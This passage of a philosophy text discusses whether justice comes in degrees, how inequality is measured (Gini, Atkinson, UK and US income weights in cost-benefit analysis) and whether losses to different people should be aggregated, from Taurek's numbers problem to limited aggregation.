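People who breathe a factory's smoke may call it unjust even if they accept that their own loss is smaller than the customers' gain, so their complaint is not that the total is too low. But people also talk as if justice came in amounts, saying that one tax system is more just than another, or that slavery is far more unjust than unequal pay. In this section, most of the numbers are incomes, and *utility* means the well-being people get from them.

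### Equal ratios

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, used mathematics to define a just distribution without measuring justice itself. He held that a distribution is just if it is proportional, and he described proportion as "equality of ratios". A proportion needs at least four terms, which here are two people's claims and the shares they receive. Suppose Ann spends twenty days bringing in a harvest and Bob spends ten, and they have £300 to divide. If their claims depend on work, Ann should get £200 and Bob £100, because 200/100 = 20/10. If Ann takes more, Aristotle would say she has too much of what is good and Bob too little.

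The days cancel out on one side and the pounds on the other, so we don't need a unit of justice, but we need to know how large one claim is relative to the other. Aristotle noted that people disagree about what gives someone a claim. Supporters of democracy say free birth, supporters of oligarchy say wealth or noble birth, and others say excellence. Unlike work, excellence has no obvious unit. If we know only that Ann is more excellent than Bob, any division that gives her more than half fits the ranking.

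The formula also doesn't measure how unjust a wrong division is. Suppose Ann should get £200 and Bob £100. If Ann gets £240 and Bob £60, each is £40 away from the just share. If they get £150 each, each is £50 away, so the equal division seems more unjust. But the two divisions are equally unjust if we compare ratios instead. Ann's share should be twice Bob's, and it is four times his in the first division and equal to his in the second, so the ratio is off by a factor of two in both.

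### Shares, institutions and acts

When people call one thing more just than another, they may be comparing distributions, the institutions that produce them, or acts. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to start from whatever distribution they consider just. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. Nozick thought that if the original distribution was just and everyone paid willingly, the new one is just too. If Chamberlain had instead stolen 25 cents from each fan, he would have acted unjustly, but a measure based only on who has what would give both cases the same score because the resulting distribution would be the same.

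The political philosopher John Rawls applied his principles to a society's basic institutions. As Estlund (2016) explains in *Just and Juster*, Rawls counted a distribution as just if just institutions had produced it. His principles still allow degrees of justice. If any reduction in the advantages of the better off would harm the worst off, Rawls called the arrangement "just through and through", but not the best just arrangement. In the best one, no change could improve the position of the worst off.

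### Just, or only more just?

Amartya Sen, who traced Arrow's result to a lack of information about well-being, argued that we can compare societies without first describing a perfectly just one. We can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing which is the highest in the world. Similarly, we can see that ending a famine or the torture of prisoners would make a society more just. Sen thought governments need such comparisons to choose between the policies available to them.

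Estlund grants this for the sake of argument, but points out that a ranking alone isn't enough even for making choices. Suppose a campaigner could either try to close a loophole that lets judges accept gifts from people whose cases they hear, or work on a smaller reform that is certain to succeed. If closing the loophole would improve justice twice as much, a 50% chance of closing it is as good as the smaller reform, but this reasoning requires an interval scale.

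Von Neumann and Morgenstern constructed such a scale from preferences between gambles. Estlund doubts that we can do the same for justice, because a lottery between two societies is not itself more or less just than a society. People who think, like Diamond, that tossing a coin for the medicine is fairer than giving it to Ann may reject this. But if a lottery can itself be just or unjust, it is a poor way to measure the justice of its outcomes.

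Even an interval scale can't express the claim that slavery is unjust, since it has no point at which injustice begins. One could reply that "unjust" works like "tall". A building is tall if it is taller than most others, and we don't need a standard of perfect height to say so. Estlund answers that slavery would be unjust even if most people were slaves.

Estlund also thinks a theory of justice needs such judgements as evidence. We build theories from opinions we already hold with confidence, and many of these are judgements that something is unjust, not that it is more unjust than something else. A theorist who uses only comparisons has to discard these judgements. Sen's defenders could keep them without trying to work out where the line between just and unjust falls. Estlund replies that if the judgements are useful, a theory of that line should make them more useful.

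This is a good argument for a line between just and unjust, but we could rank societies and draw that line without having units of justice. Someone can be sure that slavery and wage discrimination are both unjust, and that slavery is worse, without knowing what it would mean for slavery to be ten times as unjust.

The line could also be of several kinds. Justice might be like purity, which has an upper limit, or like wealth, which has degrees above and below zero. Or it might be like pregnancy, which has no degrees.

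### Degrees of inequality

Some people think that justice is equality of some kind. Two incomes are either equal or not, but Estlund argues that this tells us very little about how to rank unequal ones. Incomes of 100 and 50 are more unequal than 100 and 99. But whether 200 and 100 are more unequal than 2 and 1 depends on the measure, because the gap is a hundred times as large and the ratio is the same. Estlund concludes that no measure of inequality is purely arithmetical, and that we have to choose one for moral reasons.

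Economists ran into the same difficulty. Hugh Dalton began *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920) by observing that most people wanted less inequality but did not agree on how to measure it. The best-known measure today is the *Gini coefficient*. To calculate it, we take the average income gap across all possible pairs of people, including each person paired with themselves, and divide it by twice the average income. If two people have incomes of 4 and 16, the gap is 12 in two of the four pairs (4 and 16, 16 and 4) and 0 in the other two, so the average gap is 6. The average income is 10, so the Gini coefficient is 6/20 = 0.30. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything.

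Dalton preferred to ask how much utility is lost because incomes are unequal. Suppose utility is the square root of income. Incomes of 4 and 16 produce an average utility of 3, while two incomes of 10 produce 3.16, so inequality costs about 5% of the possible utility. But if utility has only an interval scale, we may add 1 to everyone's utility. The averages become 4 and 4.16, and the loss falls to about 4%, although nobody's income or well-being has changed.

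### The Atkinson index

In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson solved this problem by expressing the loss as income. According to Aaberge et al. (2017), his paper radically changed how economists think about inequality, though Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas a year earlier.

Atkinson's method begins with a number, ε, called *inequality aversion*. The higher it is, the faster the value of an extra pound falls as a person gets richer. An income *y* has a value of *y*^(1 − ε)/(1 − ε), or the logarithm of *y* if ε is 1. We then look for the *equally distributed equivalent*, the income that would produce the same total value if everybody had it:

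*e* = (average of *y*^(1 − ε))^(1/(1 − ε)).

When ε is 1, *e* is the geometric mean. The index is the proportion by which *e* falls short of the average income, *m*:

*A* = 1 − *e*/*m*.

For incomes of 4 and 16, the average is 10 and the results are as follows.

| Inequality aversion | Why the equal incomes are as good | Equally distributed equivalent | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 + 16 = 10 + 10 | 10 | 0 |
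| 1 | 4 × 16 = 8 × 8 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1/4 + 1/16 = 1/6.4 + 1/6.4 | 6.4 | 0.36 |

An index of 0.36 means we would give up 36% of all income to have the rest shared equally. At an inequality aversion of 1, we rank income distributions by multiplying the incomes in each, as product utilitarians do with well-being.

We can't determine from income data which level of aversion, ε, to use. The richer person here has four times as much as the poorer one. If ε is 1, an extra penny for the poorer person counts four times as much as a penny for the richer. If ε is 2, it counts sixteen times as much, so we should be willing to take 15 pence from the richer person to give the poorer one a penny, even if the other 14 are wasted. Someone who finds that excessive has a moral objection to setting ε at 2, and more accurate income data would not resolve it.

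The choice can also change which of two societies is more unequal. Estlund gives these two sets of numbers as an example of a comparison we can't make just by looking. If we treat them as incomes, the measures disagree:

| Incomes | Gini | Atkinson, aversion 1 | Atkinson, aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 100, 20, 10 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

The second society is more unequal by the Gini coefficient. It is also more unequal by Atkinson's index when inequality aversion is set to 1, but the ranking switches at about 1.4, so the first society is more unequal at 2. At high aversion, the index depends mostly on how far the poorest person is below the average, and the average is higher in the first society.

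Both societies have the same richest and poorest incomes, but the person in the middle is much better off in the first. Suppose the second society turns into the first. Nobody loses anything, yet inequality, measured by Atkinson's index with an aversion of 2, rises. If justice were equality measured in this way, the change would make society less just. By Atkinson's method, the change is still an improvement, because the equally distributed equivalent rises from 18.75 to about 24.8. In his method, how good a distribution is depends on both its average income and its inequality.

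### Priority to the worse off

*Prioritarianism* applies a similar formula to well-being. A prioritarian adds up *g*(*w*) for everyone, where *w* is a person's well-being and *g* is a function that always rises, but less and less steeply. So greater well-being is always better, and a gain of a given size matters more the worse off the person is. The square root, used in the objection to Harsanyi, is one such function.

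Suppose we can raise Ann's well-being from 1 to 4 or Bob's from 9 to 15. A utilitarian would help Bob, who gains twice as much. A prioritarian who takes the square root of each person's well-being would count Ann's gain as 2 − 1 = 1 and Bob's as 3.87 − 3 = 0.87, and so would help Ann.

Prioritarians and egalitarians often recommend the same policies for different reasons. If we lower Bob's well-being to Ann's level without helping her, an egalitarian may say that the result is better in one respect, because it is more equal. Parfit thought this *levelling down* was a serious problem for egalitarians. A prioritarian sees nothing good in it, since Bob loses and nobody gains. For a prioritarian, helping Ann matters more because she is badly off in absolute terms, and it would matter just as much if Bob didn't exist.

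To use the square root, prioritarians need a real zero for well-being, even when the same people exist in every outcome. If we add 100 to all the levels in the example, Ann's gain counts as 0.15 and Bob's as 0.28, so we should help Bob instead. Nebel's function, −e^(−*w*/λ), avoids this because adding a constant to every level doesn't change its ranking, but somebody has to choose the special amount λ. Prioritarians can fairly reply to utilitarians that this choice is no more arbitrary than giving no priority at all. But people who agree that the worse off should have priority may still disagree about how much a gain to them should count, and the theory doesn't settle this.

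### Income weights

A government can also give more weight to a poor person's pound without being prioritarian. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to assessing spending proposals, relies on Marshall's argument that extra money is worth more to the poor, which a utilitarian can accept. The guide lists justice as a component of social value, but it bases the weights on how much people benefit from extra money.

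To calculate a group's weight, analysts adjust incomes for household size and make-up, divide the national median income by the group's median income, and raise the result to the power of 1.3. A pound for a group on half the national median therefore counts as about £2.46 (2^1.3), and a pound for a group on twice the median counts as about 41 pence. The Treasury describes 1.3 as an estimate of the *elasticity of marginal utility*, which measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises.

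In February 2026 HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting used a value of 1.0 for nearly the same quantity. That value helps determine how much less a benefit counts if it goes to future people, who will probably be richer. The guidance cites estimates from 1.0 to 1.5. To see how much the choice of value matters, suppose a scheme gives £100 million to households on half the median income and costs households on the median income £220 million.

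| Elasticity | Weight on the poorer households' gain | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 1 | −£120 million |
| 1.0 | 2 | −£20 million |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | £26 million |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | £63 million |

If the elasticity is a fact about how much people benefit from money, better evidence could narrow the range. But some of the estimates come from happiness surveys, so they depend on how researchers space the answers. Stretching one end of the scale changes how quickly happiness seems to level off as income rises, which is what the elasticity measures. A prioritarian would want a weight above 2.46 even if the Treasury's estimate were perfect. Readers can't tell from a weight alone how much of it reflects the effects of money and how much reflects priority for the poor.

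British officials must show the unweighted figures next to the weighted ones. They must not reject a proposal just because its ratio of benefits to costs is below a threshold, and they must consider effects that nobody can price.

The United States briefly adopted a similar system. In November 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guide to analysing regulations. The revision let agencies weight costs and benefits by income, and recommended an elasticity of 1.4 (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2025). Agencies still had to report figures without these weights. The circular called those figures "traditionally weighted", which is accurate because counting every dollar equally is also a choice of weights. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version (*Unleashing Prosperity Through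 Deregulation*, Federal Register, 2025), and the office did so in February.

Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* defends income weights as a way to overcome bias against people on low incomes. Applying them can be hard because analysts must know who ultimately gains and loses, and a company may pass the cost of a regulation on to its customers or workers. Weights can also give the wrong result when the benefit isn't money. The EPA already values every death prevented at the same figure, so multiplying that figure by the British weights would make preventing the death of someone on half the median income count 2.46 times as much as preventing the death of someone on the median.

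Leaving out the weights also causes problems. Suppose a tax rule moves $100 million from rich to poor and costs $5 million to administer. Without weights, the $100 million cancels out and the rule scores −$5 million, however much the poor benefit. In *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, Speck (2026) quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who object that the required analysis "sets aside the transfers that are the reason for these regulations" and want tax and transfer rules to be exempt from it.

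### Counting violations of rights

All of these measures concern what people have. Someone who thinks justice is mainly about rights might instead count violations and choose whatever leads to the fewest. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. In his example, a mob is killing people and burning their homes, and punishing an innocent person would calm it. If the punishment killed one person but prevented ten murders, it would reduce the number of violations. Nozick held that it would still be wrong, because rights are *side constraints*. They limit what each of us may do in pursuing any goal, and are not a quantity to maximise.

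Rights violations are hard to count. If burglars rob a house where four people live, they may have violated one person's rights or four people's. If the police read a man's letters every day for a year, that could be one violation or 365. A total that includes both torture and petty theft would also need weights, which brings back the problem of comparing unlike values. But these difficulties don't explain Nozick's objection. One murder is plainly fewer than ten similar murders, and Nozick would still forbid committing one to prevent ten.

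If violating rights is so bad, it can seem irrational not to choose the act that leads to fewer violations. Nozick raised this objection himself. He answered it with Kant's principle that we must not use people merely as means, and by pointing out that each person has a separate life. He left open whether rights may be violated to prevent a catastrophe. Anyone who thinks they may needs at least a rough idea of how large the catastrophe has to be.

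Telling each person to minimise only their own violations doesn't help. Suppose Ann has planted a bomb that will kill five people, now regrets it, and can stop it only by killing Bob. If she does, she will have killed one person instead of five, but most defenders of constraints think she still may not kill him.

We could represent the view of people who believe in constraints with numbers by giving each person their own ranking of outcomes at each moment. In Ann's ranking at the moment of choice, killing Bob is worse than letting the bomb go off. In a bystander's ranking, five deaths may be worse than one. These rankings match the verdicts of people who believe in constraints, but they don't measure an amount of injustice that everyone has a reason to reduce, since Ann and the bystander rank the same events differently.

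Sen suggested including rights among the things that make outcomes better or worse. He imagined someone who can save a shopkeeper from a racist beating only by breaking into another man's office to learn where the attack will happen. A strict constraint against breaking in would forbid this, but Sen held that the beating can outweigh the break-in. This comparison requires us to judge that the beating is the more serious violation, but not by how much. The same reasoning seems to allow punishing the innocent person to calm the mob, unless it also matters who commits the violation. Sen accepted that this can matter, which brings his position closer to Nozick's.

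Nozick's supporters can't entirely avoid quantities either, because almost anything we do carries some risk of violating a right. If Ann must never do anything that might kill someone, she can't drive a car. Suppose instead that no single act may carry more than a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone. Two trips with a risk of 0.6 in a million each are then permissible, but one long trip with the same total risk is not, so whether she may drive depends on how we divide her driving into acts. She could instead weigh the risk against the importance of the journey, but constraints were supposed to rule out that kind of weighing.

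## Should losses to different people be added at all?

A constraint against killing limits what we may do in pursuit of a better total. Many critics of utilitarianism have a more basic worry, which applies even when we only have to decide whom to help. They doubt that we should always prevent the greater loss, even if well-being can be summed so that five deaths are five times as great a loss as one. In this section, the numbers represent how much is at stake for each person.

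### The only life he has

It makes sense for Ann to visit the dentist because an unpleasant hour now saves her from worse pain later. Utilitarians would accept the same trade if the hour were Ann's and the later pain were Bob's. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objected that utilitarians choose for a whole society the way one person chooses for herself. "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons," he wrote. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) discusses several things this could mean.

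Rawls may have been criticising one way of arguing for utilitarianism, in which a sympathetic spectator imagines everybody's pleasures and pains and chooses as if they all belonged to one person. But Gustafsson's argument from swapping places doesn't need such a spectator, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

Nozick's version concerns compensation. Ann benefits later from her hour at the dentist, but if she suffers for Bob's sake, she gets nothing back. Nozick held that using a person in this way ignores the fact that "his is the only life he has". Utilitarians reply that Bob has only one life too. Anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor accepts some losses without compensation, and the philosopher David Brink notes that this includes Rawls. This is a good answer to someone who thinks such losses are never justified, but it doesn't show that Ann should suffer whenever Bob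 would gain slightly more.

Critics also complain that utilitarians treat people as replaceable. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has enough antivenom for one of two poisoned people and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 note and two tens. They agree that something is wrong with Connie, but deny that utilitarians have to be like her. A utilitarian can care about each person separately and feel torn. An art lover may smother a fire with one painting to save five others and still regret losing that one.

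The remaining objection is that we shouldn't add different people's losses at all. Hirose (2013) argues in *Aggregation and the separateness of persons* that no interpretation of this separateness supports the objection. Temkin (2009) finds in *Aggregation within lives* that adding is often deeply implausible even within one life, as in McTaggart's case of the very long, dull life. If so, adding may seem wrong for some reason other than the boundary between people, and its opponents need a more specific argument.

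### One against five

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek imagines that David needs our whole supply of a drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each. All six are strangers to us. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to decide whom to save.

Each of the five would lose as much as David, but nobody would lose five times as much. Taurek said he would rescue five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because together they are worth five times as much to him. In a passage that Walden quotes, he said he didn't think of people in this way, and that he cared about what happens to them because each is terribly concerned about what happens to himself. Taurek also argued that David could permissibly save himself if the choice were his, and that if David may do that, we may save him.

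Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David's permission is to save *himself*. Perhaps David may also save his own arm instead of a stranger's life. By Taurek's reasoning, we could then save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, even if saving the life would require no sacrifice from us. Parfit thought we should reject any argument that leads to this conclusion.

Parfit also defended adding different people's suffering together. Ann might decide that fifty mild headaches would be worse than one migraine because she would suffer more. If fifty people each had one headache about as bad as Ann's mild ones, they would together suffer about as much as she would from all fifty. Parfit suggested that C. S. Lewis, writing about toothache, had confused the claim that other people's pain isn't more pain with the claim that it doesn't matter more. Taurek may have meant only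 the second claim. If so, he had to hold that harm to one person is just as bad as the same harm to each of a million people.

Taurek thought that always saving the larger group would fail to show equal concern for each person. Parfit answered, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." But if we can save either five people or one, tossing a coin also treats them equally, since it gives all six the same chance of survival. The principle that everyone counts equally is compatible with both giving people equal chances and adding up their claims. Parfit's better reply was that if we can save either one person's life or another's arm, a coin toss gives the second person a chance, but hardly anyone thinks this is worth the risk of a death. Fair chances have some value, but Parfit thought that four more lives outweigh it.

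### Breaking a tie

The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to show that numbers count without first adding up losses. Suppose we can save either David or Ann, and plan to toss a coin to decide. We then discover that we can save Bob along with Ann. If we still toss the coin, we do what we would have done if Bob weren't there. Scanlon objected that this doesn't give Bob's claim the same moral force as the others. He argued that if Ann's claim balances David's, Bob's should break the tie.

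Taurek's supporters can answer that the coin gives Bob the same half chance of survival as everybody else. We could also draw lots between the three, and save both Ann and Bob if either of them wins. Bob's presence then makes a difference, because it raises Ann's chance from 1/2 to 2/3, but David still has a chance. Some critics think the argument adds up claims after all, because Bob's claim outweighs David's only when we combine it with Ann's. Doggett criticises both versions of the argument in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*.

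Adding $10 to the clarinettist's pay didn't make that career better than the legal one, because the two careers weren't exactly equal. If David's and Ann's claims are like this, adding Bob's claim to Ann's might not settle whom we should save. But if the claims are exactly equal, even a small addition to one side should decide between them. Suppose that by saving Ann we could also cure somebody's sore throat. Kamm didn't think a sore throat should decide which of two people lives, so she needed to explain why Bob's life can break a tie when a sore throat can't.

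### A broadcast and an hour of pain

In an example of Scanlon's, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and will be in severe pain for an hour unless we interrupt a football match that a great many people are enjoying. If we add up the viewers' pleasures, some number of viewers must be enough to justify leaving Jones in pain, but Scanlon thought no number would be enough.

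Parfit later suggested that we should help Jones because he is so much worse off than the viewers. On this view, we can still add losses to different people, as long as we give extra weight to people who are badly off. To separate the two explanations, we need cases in which the many are the worst off. Parfit thought it would clearly be better to give five more years of life to each of a million children with cancer than fifty more years to one adult. In 1978 he had asked whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind or save any number of blind people from arthritis. Anyone we fail to help ends up with both blindness and arthritis, so the one person wouldn't be worse off than the others.

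These cases show that people who want to help Jones don't always favour preventing the largest individual loss. But Parfit's explanation doesn't fully capture Scanlon's judgement. If Jones's pain counts a billion times as much as one viewer's pleasure, the pleasure of two billion viewers outweighs it. Defenders of adding usually reply that we can't trust our intuitions about huge numbers, since a billion and a trillion viewers feel much the same to us.

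Parfit also gave an argument that doesn't rely on imagining huge numbers. Suppose we think we should give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people another minute each. A year has 525,600 minutes. In a community of 1,051,201 people, suppose we face this choice once for each person. If we always give that person the year, everyone gains a year. If we always give everyone else the minute, each person gains 1,051,200 minutes, or two years. Always choosing the year is therefore worse for everybody.

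Chappell and Meissner extend this to a single choice. They argue that the value of giving everyone a minute doesn't depend on what we do on other occasions, so if it is the better choice on average over a million occasions, it is also the better choice on one. But someone who objects to adding can accept the repeated policy, because nobody loses by it, and still reject the single choice, in which one person gives up a year and gets nothing in return. Treating the two cases alike assumes that it doesn't matter whose minutes they are, which Scanlon's supporters deny.

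### Claims that are close enough

Most of these philosophers still accept some adding. Horton (2021), in *Partial aggregation in ethics*, reports that many people think we should save some large number of people from paralysis instead of one from death, but that no number of migraines would outweigh the death. *Limited aggregation* is the view that we may add up smaller claims only if each is serious enough compared with the claim on the other side.

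The best-known version is in Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). A person's claim to help is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is *relevant* if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. On this view, we should help the group whose relevant claims have the greatest total strength.

In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve explains relevance by asking whether we could sympathise with someone who put their own claim first. Most of us could sympathise with someone who saved their own legs instead of a stranger's life, but not with someone who let a stranger die to avoid a broken finger.

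Suppose a person's claim to be saved has a strength of 100 if they would otherwise die, 20 if they would lose a limb and 2 if they would break a finger. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim competing with it. We can save one person from death, six people from losing a limb, or a hundred people from breaking a finger.

| Choice | Totals of relevant claims | Whom we should help |
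|---|---|---|
| One death or six limbs | 100 and 120 | The six |
| Six limbs or a hundred fingers | 120 and 200 | The hundred |
| A hundred fingers or one death | 0 and 100 | The dying person |

Saving the limbs takes priority over preventing the death, saving the fingers takes priority over saving the limbs, and preventing the death takes priority over saving the fingers. If these verdicts tell us which outcomes are better, each outcome is worse than one of the others. *Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) illustrates this with a runaway trolley whose driver must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If these outcomes are also ranked in a circle, the driver has a better option whichever one they choose.

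Voorhoeve's rule determines whom we should help when all three groups are present. The hundred people's fingers are irrelevant next to the death, so we help the six people who would lose limbs. If the dying person weren't there, we would help the hundred instead. The dying person's presence therefore changes which group we help without benefiting the dying person.

Voorhoeve and Kamm reply that it would be disrespectful to treat broken fingers while someone is dying, but that it would not be disrespectful to save limbs. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, finds this convincing and points out that even utilitarian choices can form a cycle. We might do the most good by giving a prize to Ann rather than Bob, to Bob rather than Chloe, and to Chloe rather than Ann, if Chloe would be miserable about losing to Ann in particular.

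This reply works less well when we choose in stages. Suppose a doctor gives up the dying person to save the six limbs. Once it is too late to save the dying person, but before treatment of the limbs starts, a hundred people at risk of broken fingers arrive, and the doctor switches to them. By following the rule at each stage, the doctor has let someone die and prevented only broken fingers. If the doctor knew from the start that this would happen, it is hard to see how respect for the dying person could justify it.

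Horton has raised objections about risk and series of decisions. Wu (2021) replies in *Aggregation and Reductio* that these objections depend on principles about choosing over time that also fail elsewhere, for example when two options are on a par. When Ann left the clarinet for the law and then went back to the clarinet on less pay, each move seemed permissible too. But the loss from Ann's choices fell on her, while somebody else died as a result of the doctor's choices.

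### Mixed groups

Tomlin's own objections concern groups in which people have claims of different strengths. Suppose a broken finger counts for 2, a lost limb for 20 and a death for 100. A lifeboat is on its way to prevent a hundred broken fingers instead of six lost limbs, because 200 is more than 120. The crew then learn that one of the hundred is dying. If we compare every claim with the strongest one in the whole situation, the fingers are now too minor to count. The totals become 100 and 120, so the crew should turn around, abandoning the hundred because one of them is in greater danger than the crew had thought.

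We can avoid this by comparing each claim only with claims in the other group. The fingers then still count, and the boat keeps going. But suppose we can save either one dying person or six people's limbs, and we choose the limbs because their total is higher. Now add eleven people with fingers at risk to the dying person's side, and a billion such people to the other side. The eleven are compared with people losing limbs, so they count and raise the total on the dying person's side to 122. The billion are compared with a death, so they don't count, and the total on their side stays at 120. By this method, we should switch to the dying person's side, even though the other side has gained almost a billion more people with the same claim.

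Tomlin tries further rules and finds similar problems. Mann, in *The relevance view*, defends the view against his criticisms.

Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, presented a related problem as a fatal dilemma. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, restates it with two hospital wards. Using our numbers, Ward A has one dying person, and Ward B has a thousand people who will each break a finger. We choose Ward A. Ten people who will each lose a limb then join Ward A, and six join Ward B. We can pair off the claims in two ways:

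| Pairing | Stronger side |
|---|---|
| The dying person against six limbs | Ward B |
| Ten limbs against a thousand fingers | Ward B |
| The dying person against a thousand fingers | Ward A |
| Ten limbs against six limbs | Ward A |

If we switch to Ward B, we abandon Ward A just after it gained more patients than Ward B did, with equally serious claims. Hart agrees with Horton that this is absurd. If we stay with Ward A, its combined patients win even though Ward B wins both of the first two comparisons. Hart argues that everyone who accepts limited aggregation must allow that combining groups can reverse comparisons, and that this isn't so bad. A football team with individually better players can lose to a team whose players work well together. Similarly, someone's impending death can change whether a broken finger counts.

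The football comparison is limited because players affect how well their teammates play, whereas the dying person doesn't make a broken finger hurt any less. Defenders of limited aggregation say the dying person instead changes what the person with the broken finger can reasonably ask of us. Hart says we need a good explanation each time combining groups reverses a comparison. By that standard, we also have to give up the rule under which we counted eleven fingers but ignored a billion.

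### Lives for convenience

Norcross argues against the judgement that no number of minor harms outweighs a death. He links mild headaches to death through a series of harms that includes sprained ankles, broken ankles and mutilation, much like the series of pains from agony to headache. Here too, anyone who wants to keep the judgement has to reject a step in the series or give up transitivity.

He adds that most of us already accept deaths for the sake of convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year. It would also make journeys slower, and few people think the government is obliged to impose it.

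Most people would still say that we may never kill an innocent person to cure headaches, however many. Norcross considers various ways to distinguish this from keeping the higher speed limit, and rejects them all. It doesn't matter that we don't know which victims a lower limit would have saved, since a governor who bombs a city without knowing who is still alive there does no less wrong than one who first learns the survivors' names. Many drivers benefit from higher limits and freely accept the risk, but the victims include children, pedestrians and people who die from air pollution. It also doesn't help to say that lawmakers merely let people die. Suppose Fred must catch a train to deliver a headache cure to a nearby town, and passes a drowning baby on the way. He would only be letting the baby die, but it seems just as hard to accept that he may do so if enough people have headaches.

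Norcross is right that the victims' anonymity doesn't explain the difference. But if faster roads save someone ten minutes a day, 250 days a year, for forty years, that person gains 100,000 minutes, or more than nine weeks. That is a much larger individual benefit than avoiding a headache, so a defender of limited aggregation may be able to count it. People who get the risk without the benefit can still object, as the neighbours of the smoky factory did.

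A later argument makes the role of risk explicit. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, starts from two judgements:

1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each face that risk than that each has a moderate headache for 24 hours.

One death seems better than exposing five million people to a tiny risk of death, because we would expect the risks to cause about five deaths. Exposing them to that risk seems better than giving each of them a headache for a day, because most people would take such a tiny risk to avoid a day of pain. If "better than" is transitive, it follows that one death is better than five million headaches.

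One could reject the first judgement. Tomlin reports that Michael Otsuka would not add up many people's small risks of death against a certain, serious harm to one person. On this view, a one-in-a-million risk of death gives each of the five million people only a very weak claim, which is irrelevant next to the claim of someone who will certainly die. Emma Curran's "Longtermism and Aggregation" (2025) raises similar doubts about projects that protect the far future, because each future person may have only a very weak claim. But if we ignore the small risks in Norcross's example, we have to save one person and expect five others to die.

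It seems easier to reject the second judgement. Each person may reasonably prefer the risk to the headache, but together the risks would lead to about five deaths, and someone who cares about how things turn out for each person can object to that. This is the egalitarian's reason for rejecting Harsanyi's premise about prospects. Rejecting it also has a drawback, because it means imposing five million headaches on people who would all rather take the risk.

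### Badness and urgency

Parfit saw that people could accept that many small harms can add up to something worse than one large harm, and still think we should prevent the large one. They could hold that how urgently we ought to help somebody "does not always correspond to the badness of outcomes". On this view, we should interrupt the broadcast even if that leads to a worse outcome than leaving Jones in pain.

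Scanlon, Kamm and Voorhoeve make claims about whom to help, so they can accept all of a utilitarian's totals but deny that these always determine what we should do. Nozick's objection about compensation is also compatible with accepting the totals. Taurek went further and doubted that different people's losses have a sum that matters at all. Temkin uses limited aggregation to say which outcomes are better, so he has to question whether "better than" is transitive. If it isn't, single numbers can't represent how good outcomes are.

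In a recent draft, *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, Patrick Wu argues that limited aggregation is an unstable compromise. Suppose a careless stage manager delays a show by a few minutes for a googol people (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Nobody has a stronger competing claim, such as a threat to their life, so limited aggregation lets us add up the inconvenience. If it does add up, the delay is an enormous catastrophe, but Wu thinks it hardly seems to matter. Anyone who agrees has a reason to think that the moral importance of what happens to different people never adds up. Those who insist that the delay is a catastrophe must admit that our intuitions about such numbers are unreliable, even though these intuitions are also the main evidence for helping Jones.

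Wu supports the second answer with a comparison from a posthumous paper by Taurek. If Ann runs a hundred metres in twenty seconds and Bob runs it in nineteen, we can say Usain Bolt is a much better sprinter than either, but not how his ability compares with the sum of theirs. Curiosity and cleverness can likewise be compared between people but not added. Wu thinks the importance of what happens to a person may be like these traits, because it also depends on that person's point of view.

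The comparison shows only that such importance might not add up, and other examples suggest that it does. Wu admits that a thousand deaths can seem disastrous when one doesn't. Supporters of limited aggregation can also accept that the delay is a catastrophe and still say that each viewer's claim is too weak to compete with a dying person's. They already distinguish urgency from badness, so the size of the total doesn't undermine their view about whom to help, though they must believe that the total is huge.

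Limited aggregation is of little use to anyone who doubts that we can measure and compare people's losses. To apply Voorhoeve's rule, we have to know how much each person stands to gain and how badly off they would otherwise be, on a common scale. We then have to decide how strong a claim must be to count, and add up the claims that are strong enough.
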